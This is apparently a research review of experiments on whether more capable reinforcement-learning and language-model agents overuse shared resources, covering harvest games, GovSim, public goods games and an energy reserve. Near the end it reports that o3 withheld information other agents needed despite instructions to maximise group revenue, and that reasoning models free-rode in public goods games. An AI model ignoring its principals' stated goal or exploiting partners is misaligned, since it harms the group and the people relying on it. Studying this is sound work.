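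In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues distinguish two reasons to defect. "Fear" means that an agent gets more reward by grabbing than by holding back when few others hold back, as is the case here. "Greed" means that it gets more by grabbing even when many others hold back. They count a game as a social dilemma if at least one of these holds and if each agent gets more reward when everyone holds back than when everyone grabs or when it alone holds back.

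A diagram covers only the two policies that the tester chose. An agent at the lake that took 10 tons a month for eleven months and 60 in the twelfth would get 170 tons while the others held back, which is more than either choice in the table gives. The source of the policies therefore matters. SocialJax took its cooperators from training runs in which all agents shared one reward, and its defectors from runs in which each agent had its own. OpenSocialJax used one language model throughout and changed only whether the instructions told an agent to care about the group or only about itself. Perolat and colleagues compared agents that could fire the beam with agents that could not. Late in training, an agent got more reward if it could fire, whatever the others did, although the average reward was highest when seven agents could not.

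### Control runs

When a group depletes its resource, further runs can help find the cause. Putting one agent alone on the resource shows whether it can manage regrowth, but only if that agent is able to destroy the stock. Perolat and colleagues designed their large map so that a single agent could not remove all the apples. A healthy stock there would not have shown that the agent could manage regrowth, so they ran the lone agent on a small map that even a random player sometimes empties.

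Random agents provide a baseline without skill or intention, but their results depend heavily on the environment. They do well in the commons harvest game, as the start of training showed. In GovSim's lake, five agents that each ask for a random amount between 0 and 100 tons cause a collapse in the first month more than 99% of the time. Outperforming random agents is therefore a low standard in GovSim and a much higher one in the harvest game. OpenSocialJax also includes a scripted agent that eats every apple as soon as it can, which provides a baseline for skilled agents without restraint.

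If agents know the sustainable yield and still exceed it, miscalculation does not explain their overuse. Piatti and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This sentence both supplies the number and prompts the agent to imagine everyone acting alike, so a cleaner test would give one set of agents only the number and another set the full sentence. Piatti and colleagues also tested each model's understanding outside a group, with 150 separate problems on each of four skills, such as predicting regrowth and calculating the limit.

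Two other controls change the incentives. The first gives all agents one shared reward, which removes the conflict between them. If they then preserve the stock, that shows they can learn to. On SocialJax's open map, sharing the reward raised the average return from 67 to 420. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead kept the rewards separate but gave their agents a reserve that could replace more energy than they needed. If agents drain even that reserve, they are not responding to scarcity.

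A tester can disable fighting to find out how much it affects the resource. When Perolat and colleagues removed the beam that their agents fought with, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended, so the healthier stock in the original game had depended on the beam.

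## Varying the capability of agents trained by reinforcement

The claim that more capable learning agents compete harder for shared resources goes back to Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks in two games. Agents with larger networks attacked each other more in one game and cooperated more in the other. Neither game has a stock that the agents can deplete, so these experiments provide little evidence about overuse. Testing overuse requires experiments with the commons harvest game, but few of those deliberately vary capability.

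### Gathering and Wolfpack

In both games, two learning agents act on a grid in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side. At each step it can move one square in any of four directions, turn, stand still or fire a beam. The agents learn independently, using Q-learning, like those in the commons harvest game.

In Gathering, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple comes back after a fixed number of steps. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's reward, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself for a while. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression as the number of times the agents fired per step while both were in the game.

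Pairs of agents were trained for 40 million steps under different settings. Agents fired more when apples took longer to come back and when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where further training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

Leibo and colleagues then matched the most peaceful agents against the most aggressive ones. When the rewards formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each agent does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither is aggressive than if both are. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets.

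In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are that close. A wolf can make the capture alone, which counts as defection. The wolves hunted together more often when the reward for a joint capture was larger or the qualifying distance was longer. Some pairs met before hunting, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

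### Changing the agents instead of the game

In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues kept the games the same and varied the agents' discount factor, network size, and amount of stored experience, which is the number of recent steps an agent keeps in memory to learn from. They compared storing 100,000 steps with storing a million.

| Change to the agents | Firing in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
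|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| More stored experience | Less | Less |
| Larger network | More | Less |

Leibo and colleagues explain the opposite effects of network size by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the other agent, but it has to track and aim at a moving target to attack. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler because hunting together requires each wolf to take account of where the other is. On this account, a larger network helps agents learn whichever behaviour is more complicated, whether that behaviour is selfish or cooperative.

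Patience increases fighting because an attacker gives up apples now to get more later. Suppose two agents each collect one apple per step. One stops collecting for 10 steps to chase and hit its rival, then collects two apples per step for the 25 steps that the rival is away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the attacker loses 9.6 apples in present value during the chase and gains 20.1 from the rival's absence, so the attack is worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses 6.5 and gains only 3.2. A longer removal time makes agents more aggressive because it increases this gain. If apples come back faster than one agent can pick them, removing the rival gains nothing, and Leibo and colleagues found that even patient agents then left each other alone.

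Patience had a different effect in the lake, where it gave a lone user a reason to leave fish in the water. A patient agent puts more weight on delayed rewards, which can come from a healthier stock or from the absence of a competitor.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that stored experience helps agents in Gathering dodge the beam more than it helps them aim it. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more examples for learning to hunt together.

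### Why this is a result about fighting

An apple in Gathering grows back after the same delay no matter how many others the agents have taken. If the delay is 50 steps, each apple square can supply about 20 apples in an episode, and agents get the most by picking every apple as soon as it appears. The apples therefore can't be overused. An agent counts as "cooperative" in this game if it doesn't attack, however many apples it takes. Leibo and colleagues mention games with renewable resources as a possible extension.

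The evidence on network size is also thin, because two sizes are too few to show whether aggression keeps rising with size, levels off or falls again. The explanation came after the result, and Leibo and colleagues did not test it separately. One way to test it would be to widen the beam until aiming takes almost no skill. If the explanation is right, agents with small networks should then fight nearly as much as those with large ones.

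The same reasoning is not enough to predict whether larger networks make a group of agents more or less restrained when a resource can run out. Stripping a map of apples is easy, since an agent only has to walk to the nearest one. Restraint is harder, because the agent has to notice how many apples remain around each one before picking it. A larger network could therefore help an agent show restraint. But it only helps the agent learn behaviour that brings it more reward, and an apple left for later brings it nothing if a neighbour takes it.

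### How growing skill depletes a resource

In the commons harvest game, Perolat and colleagues followed twelve agents through training and divided what happened into three phases:

| Phase | Episodes | Group's harvest | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naivety | Up to about 900 | Close to the highest it ever reaches | Agents wander, then learn to head for dense patches of apples, and stop using the beam |
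| Tragedy | About 900 to 1,500 | Falls to less than half of what random movement brought | Agents harvest as fast as they can, and at the worst point no apples are left about 500 steps into the episode |
| Maturity | From about 1,500 | Recovers to slightly above its starting level | Agents fire at one another, first only when apples are scarce and later when they are plentiful |

The networks, the discount factor and the game stayed the same throughout, so the collapse came from what the agents had learned. As each agent got better at finding apples, the group ended up with fewer of them. This is the most direct evidence that harvesting skill can lead to overuse, and it agrees with the fishery model described earlier, in which each improvement in skill lowers the stock under open access.

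The recovery is harder to interpret as a gain in capability, because it depended on agents removing one another. Their growing aggression fits what Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering, where scarcity led to fighting. The experimenters set the scarcity in Gathering, whereas the agents in the commons harvest game caused it themselves. Once these agents had learned to fight, they kept fighting even when apples were plentiful again.

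*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar collapse with five agents. The selfish agents did well early in training, but as they became more efficient, they used up the apples earlier in each episode and the total harvest fell. On average, they picked apples a tenth of the way through the episode, whereas an even harvest would put the average at halfway. In this version the beam fines its target instead of removing it, and the selfish agents did not recover. This supports the idea that removal caused the recovery in the other experiment, although the two experiments also differ in learning method and number of agents.

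A tester should therefore measure the stock several times during training, not only at the end. Agents may look safe after 500 episodes only because they are unskilled, and after 4,000 because they keep one another away from the resource by force.

### Network size, speed and patience in a commons

Perolat and colleagues also mixed different kinds of agents in one group and plotted the results as Schelling diagrams. In one comparison, some agents had a small network with a single hidden layer of 5 units, and others had the standard network with two hidden layers of 32 units. A second mixed fast agents with slow ones, and a third mixed agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9. Perolat and colleagues draw no conclusions about capability from these diagrams, which appear in an appendix. The diagrams plot reward rather than the stock of apples, so they cannot show by themselves which kind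 of agent depletes it.

The design is still worth copying because testers can use it to find out whether upgrading one agent hurts the group, which they can't learn from a group of identical agents. Suppose the line for large networks is above the line for small ones at every point, but the average reward falls as large networks become more common. Each owner then gains by upgrading their agent, but the upgrade lowers the owners' combined reward. This is a second social dilemma, among the people who choose the agents. If the average rises instead, upgrades are good for everyone. To link either result to overuse, a tester would have to record how many apples remain at each point in the diagram.

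Few later studies have varied network size in a commons that agents can deplete. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) comes close. It simulates populations that grow to more than 60,000 agents, which gather food and water and have offspring if they collect enough, and it tests networks of different sizes and structures. But these agents receive no rewards, and their networks change only through random mutation when they reproduce, so the simulations cannot show how network size affects what agents learn from rewards.

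*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares two types of network in the commons harvest game. A feed-forward network reacts only to what the agent sees now, while a recurrent one also carries over information from earlier steps. The recurrent agents harvested less, although memory could plausibly help an agent keep track of a patch of apples or a greedy neighbour. The agents' rewards depend partly on how the group is doing, so the result may not hold for purely selfish agents.

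The missing experiment would not be hard to run. It would use the commons harvest game with at least four network sizes and with the beam switched off, so that fighting cannot hide overuse. For each size, training a lone agent on a small map would show whether the network is large enough to learn how apples regrow. Training a group of agents of that size would then show whether the group depletes the apples. Each condition would need several runs, because learning can vary between runs.

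### Longer training and other algorithms

If selfish agents recover with enough training, a tester could simply wait. Whether they do seems to depend on the learning algorithm.

In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) trained selfish agents in the commons harvest game with two algorithms. With Q-learning, they reproduced the collapse and recovery that Perolat and colleagues had reported, though they show only one run. The second algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which directly adjusts the probability of each action in small steps and which many researchers now prefer. The PPO agents overharvested and never recovered, even after prolonged training and under various settings.

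Caftory and colleagues suggest that the reason may be how the two algorithms use experience. PPO learns only from what the agents have just done, so once they all strip the map, they can learn only from episodes with a stripped map. Q-learning also draws on stored experience, some of which may come from before the collapse. This explanation is plausible but untested. The PPO agents may also never have learned to remove one another often enough for the apples to regrow. Comparing how much time agents spent out of the game under each algorithm would help decide between the two explanations.

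PPO agents can show restraint. They avoided the collapse when Caftory and colleagues replaced the usual reward with one that a model had learned from comparing whole episodes by their total harvest. One version of this learned reward gave agents less for taking an apple with no others around it than for taking one with all four neighbours present.

Selfish PPO agents can also preserve apples without any change to their reward. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained one agent alone and then added others one at a time, with 9,000 episodes of training at each stage. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five runs, but groups of five to seven stripped the map. These agents had already learned to harvest well while training alone, so lack of skill does not explain why the larger groups collapsed.

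Other comparisons vary more than the algorithm. On SocialJax's open map, Guo and colleagues found an average of 0.9 apples left when PPO agents each learned from their own reward, and 23.7 when they shared a reward. The other methods left between 18 and 38 apples, but they also gave agents a stake in the group's reward or used information about the whole group in training. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a selfish agent would do better with a different algorithm.

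The same caution applies to *Kant-Q*. It learns one action for all agents, so no agent can consider taking more while the rest hold back. With another algorithm in the same comparison, agents overused the lake in 16% of their monthly decisions and their catches were unequal.

Longer training also doesn't always help agents that care about the group. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* extends the training of its recurrent agents from 7 to 14 million steps to check whether they had harvested less only because they needed more time. Most barely changed, and one version collapsed as its agents fought each other with the beam. Only agents that learned from the others' true rewards kept improving.

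A safe result with one algorithm is therefore weak evidence that another is safe. Anyone who plans to use PPO agents should test PPO agents and repeat the test whenever they change how long the agents train.

### Agents that anticipate how others learn

The agents described so far treat other agents as part of the environment. A more capable agent could take into account that the others are learning too, and that its own behaviour affects what they learn. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

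This line of work began with LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to get more reward against the other agents' current policies. A LOLA agent first works out how the other agent's policy would change after one step of learning, then adjusts its own policy to do well against the changed one. It can therefore detect when being generous now would teach the other agent to be generous later, which an ordinary learner cannot do. However, the calculation is demanding, and researchers at first tested such methods mainly in small two-player games.

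Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to get a similar effect, and showed mathematically that LOLA relies on the same mechanism. Their method uses the advantage of an action, which is how much more future reward it brings than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. An ordinary learner makes an action more likely if its own advantage, *A*, is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces *A* with

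*A** = *A* + *βγPB*

where *B* is the sum of the other agents' advantages at this step, *P* is the discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages, *γ* is the discount factor and *β* sets how much weight the extra term gets. *P* is positive if the agent has recently done better than expected.

Suppose leaving an apple on the tree has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its neighbours, and *βγ* is 0.5. If things have gone well for the agent, with *P* at 2, then *A** is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, and the agent learns to leave the apple. If things have gone badly, with *P* at −2, then *A** is −4, and it learns to take the apple. The agent helps the others when the interaction has gone well for it and stops helping when it has gone badly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues' agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies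 the other player's last move.

To use the method, an agent must learn to estimate the others' advantages from their rewards. Access to those rewards is easy to arrange when one developer trains all the agents, but may be impossible when the agents belong to different owners who keep their rewards private.

Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment on the open map of Melting Pot's commons harvest game, which has seven agents and six patches of apples. During training, five agents used the current policy and two used older versions of it. In the tests, five copies of the trained agent shared the map with two unfamiliar agents that exploit the resource. The score is the average reward of the five copies, on a scale where random agents get 0 and a baseline agent trained as an exploiter gets 1. Advantage Alignment scored 1.63, ordinary PPO scored 0.94, and PPO agents trained on the sum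 of everyone's rewards scored 0.39. More apple patches also survived for longer with Advantage Alignment than with either version of PPO.

These scores come from the best of ten training runs, as the rules of the Melting Pot contest prescribe. A typical run might do much worse. They also measure how well the five copies did for themselves, which is not the same as how well they looked after the apples. What the agents learned depended on the weight *β*:

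- At 0.5, most runs produced greedy agents that ate apples as fast as they could.
- At 1, agents each guarded a patch, fired at anyone who came near and harvested it with moderate restraint. These agents got the best test score.
- At 2, most runs produced agents that moved around the patches in a fixed pattern and ate only some of the apples on each. This earned the group the most when everyone did it, but greedy strangers exploited it and its test score was poor.

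So the high score came from agents that combined restraint with force. The most restrained agents could not protect what they had saved. Learning about other agents reduced overuse here, but partly by the same means as in Perolat and colleagues' experiment, where agents kept competitors away from the apples.

Eccles and colleagues had earlier influenced a selfish learner without modelling how it learns. They placed one selfish agent among four imitators, which received an extra reward for matching its behaviour. To score that behaviour, they counted how many apples were growing near each one that an agent picked, up to three, and gave recent choices more weight. The imitators' extra reward was

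−(imitator's score − selfish agent's score)²

If the selfish agent stripped a patch, the imitators soon did the same and everyone's harvest fell, including its own. If it picked only from full patches, the imitators did too. The harvest still collapsed early in training but then recovered, and agents spread it more evenly over the episode. In a second version, the imitators learned for themselves which actions helped or harmed them. This also worked, but more slowly and less well.

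The restraint may last only as long as the imitators are there. Eccles and colleagues tested this in a different game, in which apples grow only if agents clean a river. They took a selfish agent that had learned to clean alongside imitators and let several copies of it continue learning together. Without imitators, cleaning no longer raised an agent's own reward, so the copies soon cleaned less and their harvest dropped.

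Later work applies opponent shaping outside grid worlds. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies Advantage Alignment to investment decisions, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models in social dilemmas. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language-model agent whose payoffs had been changed to make mutual cooperation its best outcome induced cooperation from a partner that was still learning, in every run of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With other payoffs, an agent can use the same ability to exploit its partner. Both language-model studies use small games with no stock to deplete, so they don't show whether shaping would help such agents preserve a shared resource.

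## Varying the capability of language-model agents

GovSim's agents only have to say how much of the resource they will take, so the models differ mainly in their reasoning, such as working out how much the stock can replace or what the other agents will do. Experiments have found mixed effects of reasoning. Stronger models were better at preserving GovSim's resources, but in games where players choose whether to pay into a common fund, models that reason at length were more selfish than models that answer at once.

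### Stronger models did better in GovSim

In their main comparison, Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested thirteen models and ran each one five times in each of the three scenarios. Eight of the models never kept a resource going for the full 12 months.

| Model | Survival rate | Average survival time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
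| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| The other eight | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Most of the weaker groups ruined the resource in the first month, before the agents had a chance to talk. The agents may have misunderstood the resource, taking too much without realizing how this would affect the stock, or they may have been greedy, taking too much even though they knew what would happen. Information can correct a misunderstanding, but a greedy agent needs a rule or a different goal.

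Piatti and colleagues tried giving the agents information, using the sentence described earlier about everyone taking more than a stated amount. They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" On average, survival time rose by 4 months, each agent's catch by 29 units and efficiency by 24 percentage points. These gains suggest that many of the weaker models had misunderstood the resource.

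The separate tests of understanding support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Models that scored higher also survived longer in GovSim, and the score for choosing a sustainable amount when alone accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time. But that test measures willingness as well as understanding. Models good at one of these tasks also tend to be good at the others, so the correlations can't show which skill made the difference.

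Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the lake scenario with some of the same models and several new ones, using only a few runs of each. The added sentence had very different effects on different models:

| Model | Months survived without the sentence | Months survived with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 |
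| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |

The weakest models could not use the sentence, for several mid-level models it was enough on its own, and the strongest did not need it. We would expect this pattern if misunderstanding caused the early collapses.

The sentence probably helped GPT-4o's agents because of the number in it, rather than as a moral appeal. Without the sentence, they never took too much, but each caught only 71 of the 120 tons it could have caught over the year. With it, each caught 116 tons, an increase that an appeal for restraint would not explain.

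Curvo and colleagues also mixed models. When one GPT-4o-mini agent shared the lake with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it took too much in the first month, then cut back after the others explained the limit, and the lake survived in every run. This suggests that the agent had misunderstood the limit, but it may also have been trying to get ahead of the others. In a conversation the paper reproduces, a GPT-4o-mini agent says it caught 20 tons because "I thought it might help me get ahead", and it offers to take 10 if everyone else does.

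### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models do better on average but not reliably. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight of them on a lake with GovSim's capacity and regrowth, running each model five times. Each of the five agents also needed 7 tons a round to stay in the game, so the group needed 35 of the 50 tons that the lake could replace. The results here are for groups that could talk but could not make rules:

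| Model | Runs in which any agent lasted 12 rounds | Rounds in which the group took more than 50 tons | Average number of agents left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 of 5 | 0% | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 5% | 4.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 of 5 | 0% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 of 5 | 10% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 of 5 | 7% | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | 21% | 3.0 |
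| Mistral Small 4 | 3 of 5 | 23% | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 100% | 0 |

For three of the four developers, the larger models lasted at least as often as the smaller ones, but five runs are too few to rank models that differ by one or two runs.

Groups now fail in different ways, too. In Rehm's experiments, a single agent took more than the whole group's limit in at most about 1% of harvests. Groups that depleted the lake did so through many smaller excesses. By contrast, groups of Mistral Large 3 agents never took more than the lake could replace, but most of their agents dropped out because they did not get their 7 tons. A tester who looked only at the stock would have rated this model among the best, although its agents were apparently too cautious to catch enough.

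An agent can understand a resource and still fail to preserve it. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four agents a shared pool of $120, which doubles each round but is capped at $120. Each agent can take up to $30 a round, and earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves in the pool. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and o3 kept the pool going for 12 rounds in every run, while o4-mini did so in two of five.

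The pool is an easier test than the lake. An agent that takes another $3 gains $1 but loses 75 cents from its share of the remainder, so it is only 25 cents better off that round. In the lake, an agent keeps every extra ton it catches. This weaker incentive to take more may be why GPT-4o-mini preserved the pool even though it emptied the lake in a month.

Borah then let one agent, the "king", move last and take any amount of what remained. GPT-4o still preserved the pool in every run and o3 did so in two runs of five, but the other four models always exhausted it. The pool lasted an average of 3.8 rounds with GPT-5 and one round with GPT-4o-mini. Yet in separate tests, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, and at least 92% of the time each of the six models recognised that restraint yields more over several rounds.

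Greed does not fully explain this either, because a king earns less by grabbing early. If the other three agents take $15 each, $75 remains. A king that takes all of it earns $25 once, while one that takes $15 earns $20 every round, or $240 over the whole game. These agents could tell when the last round would come, so a clever selfish king would wait until then to take everything. In the surviving runs, GPT-4o and o3 came close to this, taking little at first and a large share at the end. The kings that grabbed early could answer the test questions but didn't act on the answers, so passing such a test doesn't show that an agent will use what it knows.

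### Reasoning models that keep their money

Evidence that reasoning makes models more selfish comes mainly from another kind of experiment. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used six short games from experimental economics. Three of them measure cooperation:

- In the dictator game, the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives double.
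- In the public goods game, each of four players keeps 100 points or pays them into a fund, which the experimenters double and divide equally among all four.

The other three games measure willingness to punish. Li and Shirado compared models from four developers with versions that reason before answering. They ran each game 100 times per model.

| Without and with reasoning | Average share given, dictator game | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods game |
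|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

Cooperation fell in every comparison, but by very different amounts. Claude still cooperated almost every time, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. Much of the difference between developers must come from something other than reasoning, and their training methods are an obvious candidate.

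GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o alone. It contributed to the public good 96% of the time when it answered at once, but 33% of the time when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut contributions by more than half. The instructions set no goal, but in one trial the last step GPT-4o wrote was to secure its self-interest.

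Selfish models also affected their partners. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four that played a public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. Over the rounds, GPT-4o contributed less often and o1 more often, and in groups with two of each, the overall contribution rate settled below 50%. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also finds more free-riding by reasoning models when players can choose to join a group that punishes free-riders.

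### Why contributing differs from harvesting

None of these games has a stock of resources that carries over between rounds. In the public goods game, every player gets 100 new points each round regardless of earlier play, and failing to contribute in one round doesn't shrink the fund in the next. The game can show whether a model is willing to give something up for the group, but not whether it would deplete a shared resource.

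Self-interest also favors different choices in the two games. A player who puts 100 points into the fund gets 50 back, and so loses 50 points whatever the others do. In the lake, an agent whose four partners limit their catch gets 120 tons over a year if it does the same, and only 60 if it doesn't. An agent that reasons well about its own interest will therefore keep its points in a single public goods game, but may leave fish in the lake. Li and Shirado's results do not imply that the same models would overfish.

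The public goods game takes only a few sentences to explain, so there is almost nothing in it to misunderstand. In GovSim, a model has to work out correctly how the resource regrows before its goals can much affect the outcome. Better reasoning can therefore improve results in GovSim by preventing mistakes, while in the public goods game it can only change whether the model acts on the selfish calculation.

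The agents' instructions also differ. GovSim tells its agents to maximise their long-run income. Li and Shirado's prompts state that preferable strategies, trust and future interaction are all uncertain, which leaves the model to choose its own goal.

### Overuse of an energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested language models on a resource that does have a stock, and compared the results with calculated benchmarks. Four copies of one model shared the energy reserve described earlier for 24 rounds. The researchers instructed each agent to keep its own electricity supply going throughout the run, and warned that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower its future capacity for everyone. They did not ask the agents to cooperate, and the agents could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken.

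The researchers kept demand at 11 kWh per round and changed only how fast the reserve refilled. The table gives the average shortfall below the level at which the reserve grows fastest. The "social planner" benchmark is a calculation that maximises the whole group's service. The researchers call the other benchmark "open access", but it has the same four users, each maximising its own service.

| | Reserve can replace 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
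|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13.2% | 39.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0% | 0% | 35.5% | 57.6% |
| Social planner, discount factor 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Selfish users, discount factor 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Selfish users, discount factor 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 58.2% |

The agents left the reserve healthy when it could meet their demand, so they were not just taking as much as possible. All three models overused it when it couldn't. In the last column, the agents emptied the reserve almost completely in 29 of the 30 runs, and nearly all of the resulting shortages came in the second half of the run. To avoid this, each agent would at first have had to save about half a kWh a night of the 3 kWh it could switch off.

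This overuse harmed the agents that caused it. Patient selfish users would have preserved the reserve, so self-interest alone does not explain the result. The agents' use resembles that of selfish users who care less about the future, but this does not show that the models have a discount factor of 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that limited planning, partial understanding of how the reserve refills and failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern, and that their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

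A useful test would be to run a single agent on a reserve a quarter of the size. If it drained that reserve too, the presence of other users could not be the cause of the overuse. Telling agents the most each user could sustainably take would then test whether they had misunderstood the reserve.

### Does one explanation fit both sets of results?

Capability may work in two stages, which would reconcile these results. At first, better reasoning removes overuse that comes from misunderstanding. Once an agent understands the resource, further reasoning makes it better at pursuing whatever goal its training or prompt gave it, which may help or harm the stock. On this view, GovSim's weaker models were still at the first stage, while the public goods game is so simple that it shows only the second.

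The best test is to vary reasoning within one model, since two models usually differ in other ways too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests Gemini at four levels of reasoning effort in a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told each player how similar its partner was. A similar partner is more likely to make the same choice, which makes cooperation more attractive. With the standard payoffs, a player that maximises its expected payoff should defect below 50% similarity and cooperate above it. At high effort, Gemini switched sharply at that point. More reasoning brought its choices closer to the payoff-maximising ones, rather than making it more selfish or more generous in general.

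*The Memory Curse* (2026) compares agents with and without explicit reasoning in four social dilemmas. Without explicit reasoning, cooperation in some games varied widely between runs of the same model. Turning reasoning off may therefore make agents less predictable, but not necessarily more generous.

Extra reasoning has had mixed results on resources with a stock. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated their runs of the scarcest version of the energy reserve with high reasoning effort. Gemini's shortfall dropped from 45.5% to 10.2%, which fits the idea that its agents had not thought the problem through. GPT's rose from 39.4% to 46.3% and Grok's from 57.6% to 58.1%, changes small enough to be due to chance. Those two models either needed something besides more reasoning or did not use the extra effort well. Rehm found that extended reasoning also helped groups that wrote their own rules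 under severe scarcity.

There is good evidence that the prompt influences how much agents take, even when it says nothing new about the resource. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept GovSim's rules the same and added statements about how the agents regarded, trusted or influenced one another. With three agents, they compared all-positive statements with all-negative ones for four models and three kinds of relation. Positive statements led to clearly more sustainable use in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The statements did not change how the resource regrows, so misunderstanding can't be the only thing that determines how much these models harvest. However, positive statements did not always lead to more sustainable use than a prompt that didn't mention relations.

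The form of reasoning also matters. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of reasoning instructions in a version of GovSim without conversation. The first told agents to predict what the others would do and choose the best response. The second told them to consider their own role and whether the group had to divide the resource. The total catch was 207 with the first set and 400 with the second, so modelling other agents helped the group less than looking for a fair division. But the second set also hints at the solution, so the two sets differ in the aim they give agents as well as the method.

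Two findings don't fit the two-stage account well. The early-grabbing kings and the users of the energy reserve damaged their own interests, so they were not pursuing a selfish goal competently. The tests make simple misunderstanding unlikely, at least for the kings. There may be an intermediate problem, in which a model can do the calculation when asked but doesn't do it unprompted while playing.

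*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) raises the other difficulty. It studied ten agents that needed pieces of information from one another. An agent lost nothing by sending information, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as perfectly cooperative agents would have, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% when a program answered every request for information, but only 15% when a program made the requests and o3 had to answer them. It could do the task but withheld information that others needed, even though it gained nothing by refusing. The experiment shows that a capable model may not follow the goal in its prompt, but it does not show that o3 would overfish, because no resource in it runs down.

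The two-stage account is testable only if a tester checks what an agent understands and what it is trying to achieve separately from how much it takes. If the tester infers the goal from the behaviour, the account can explain any result. For example, one could reconcile o3's result with the account by saying that training had given o3 a different goal.

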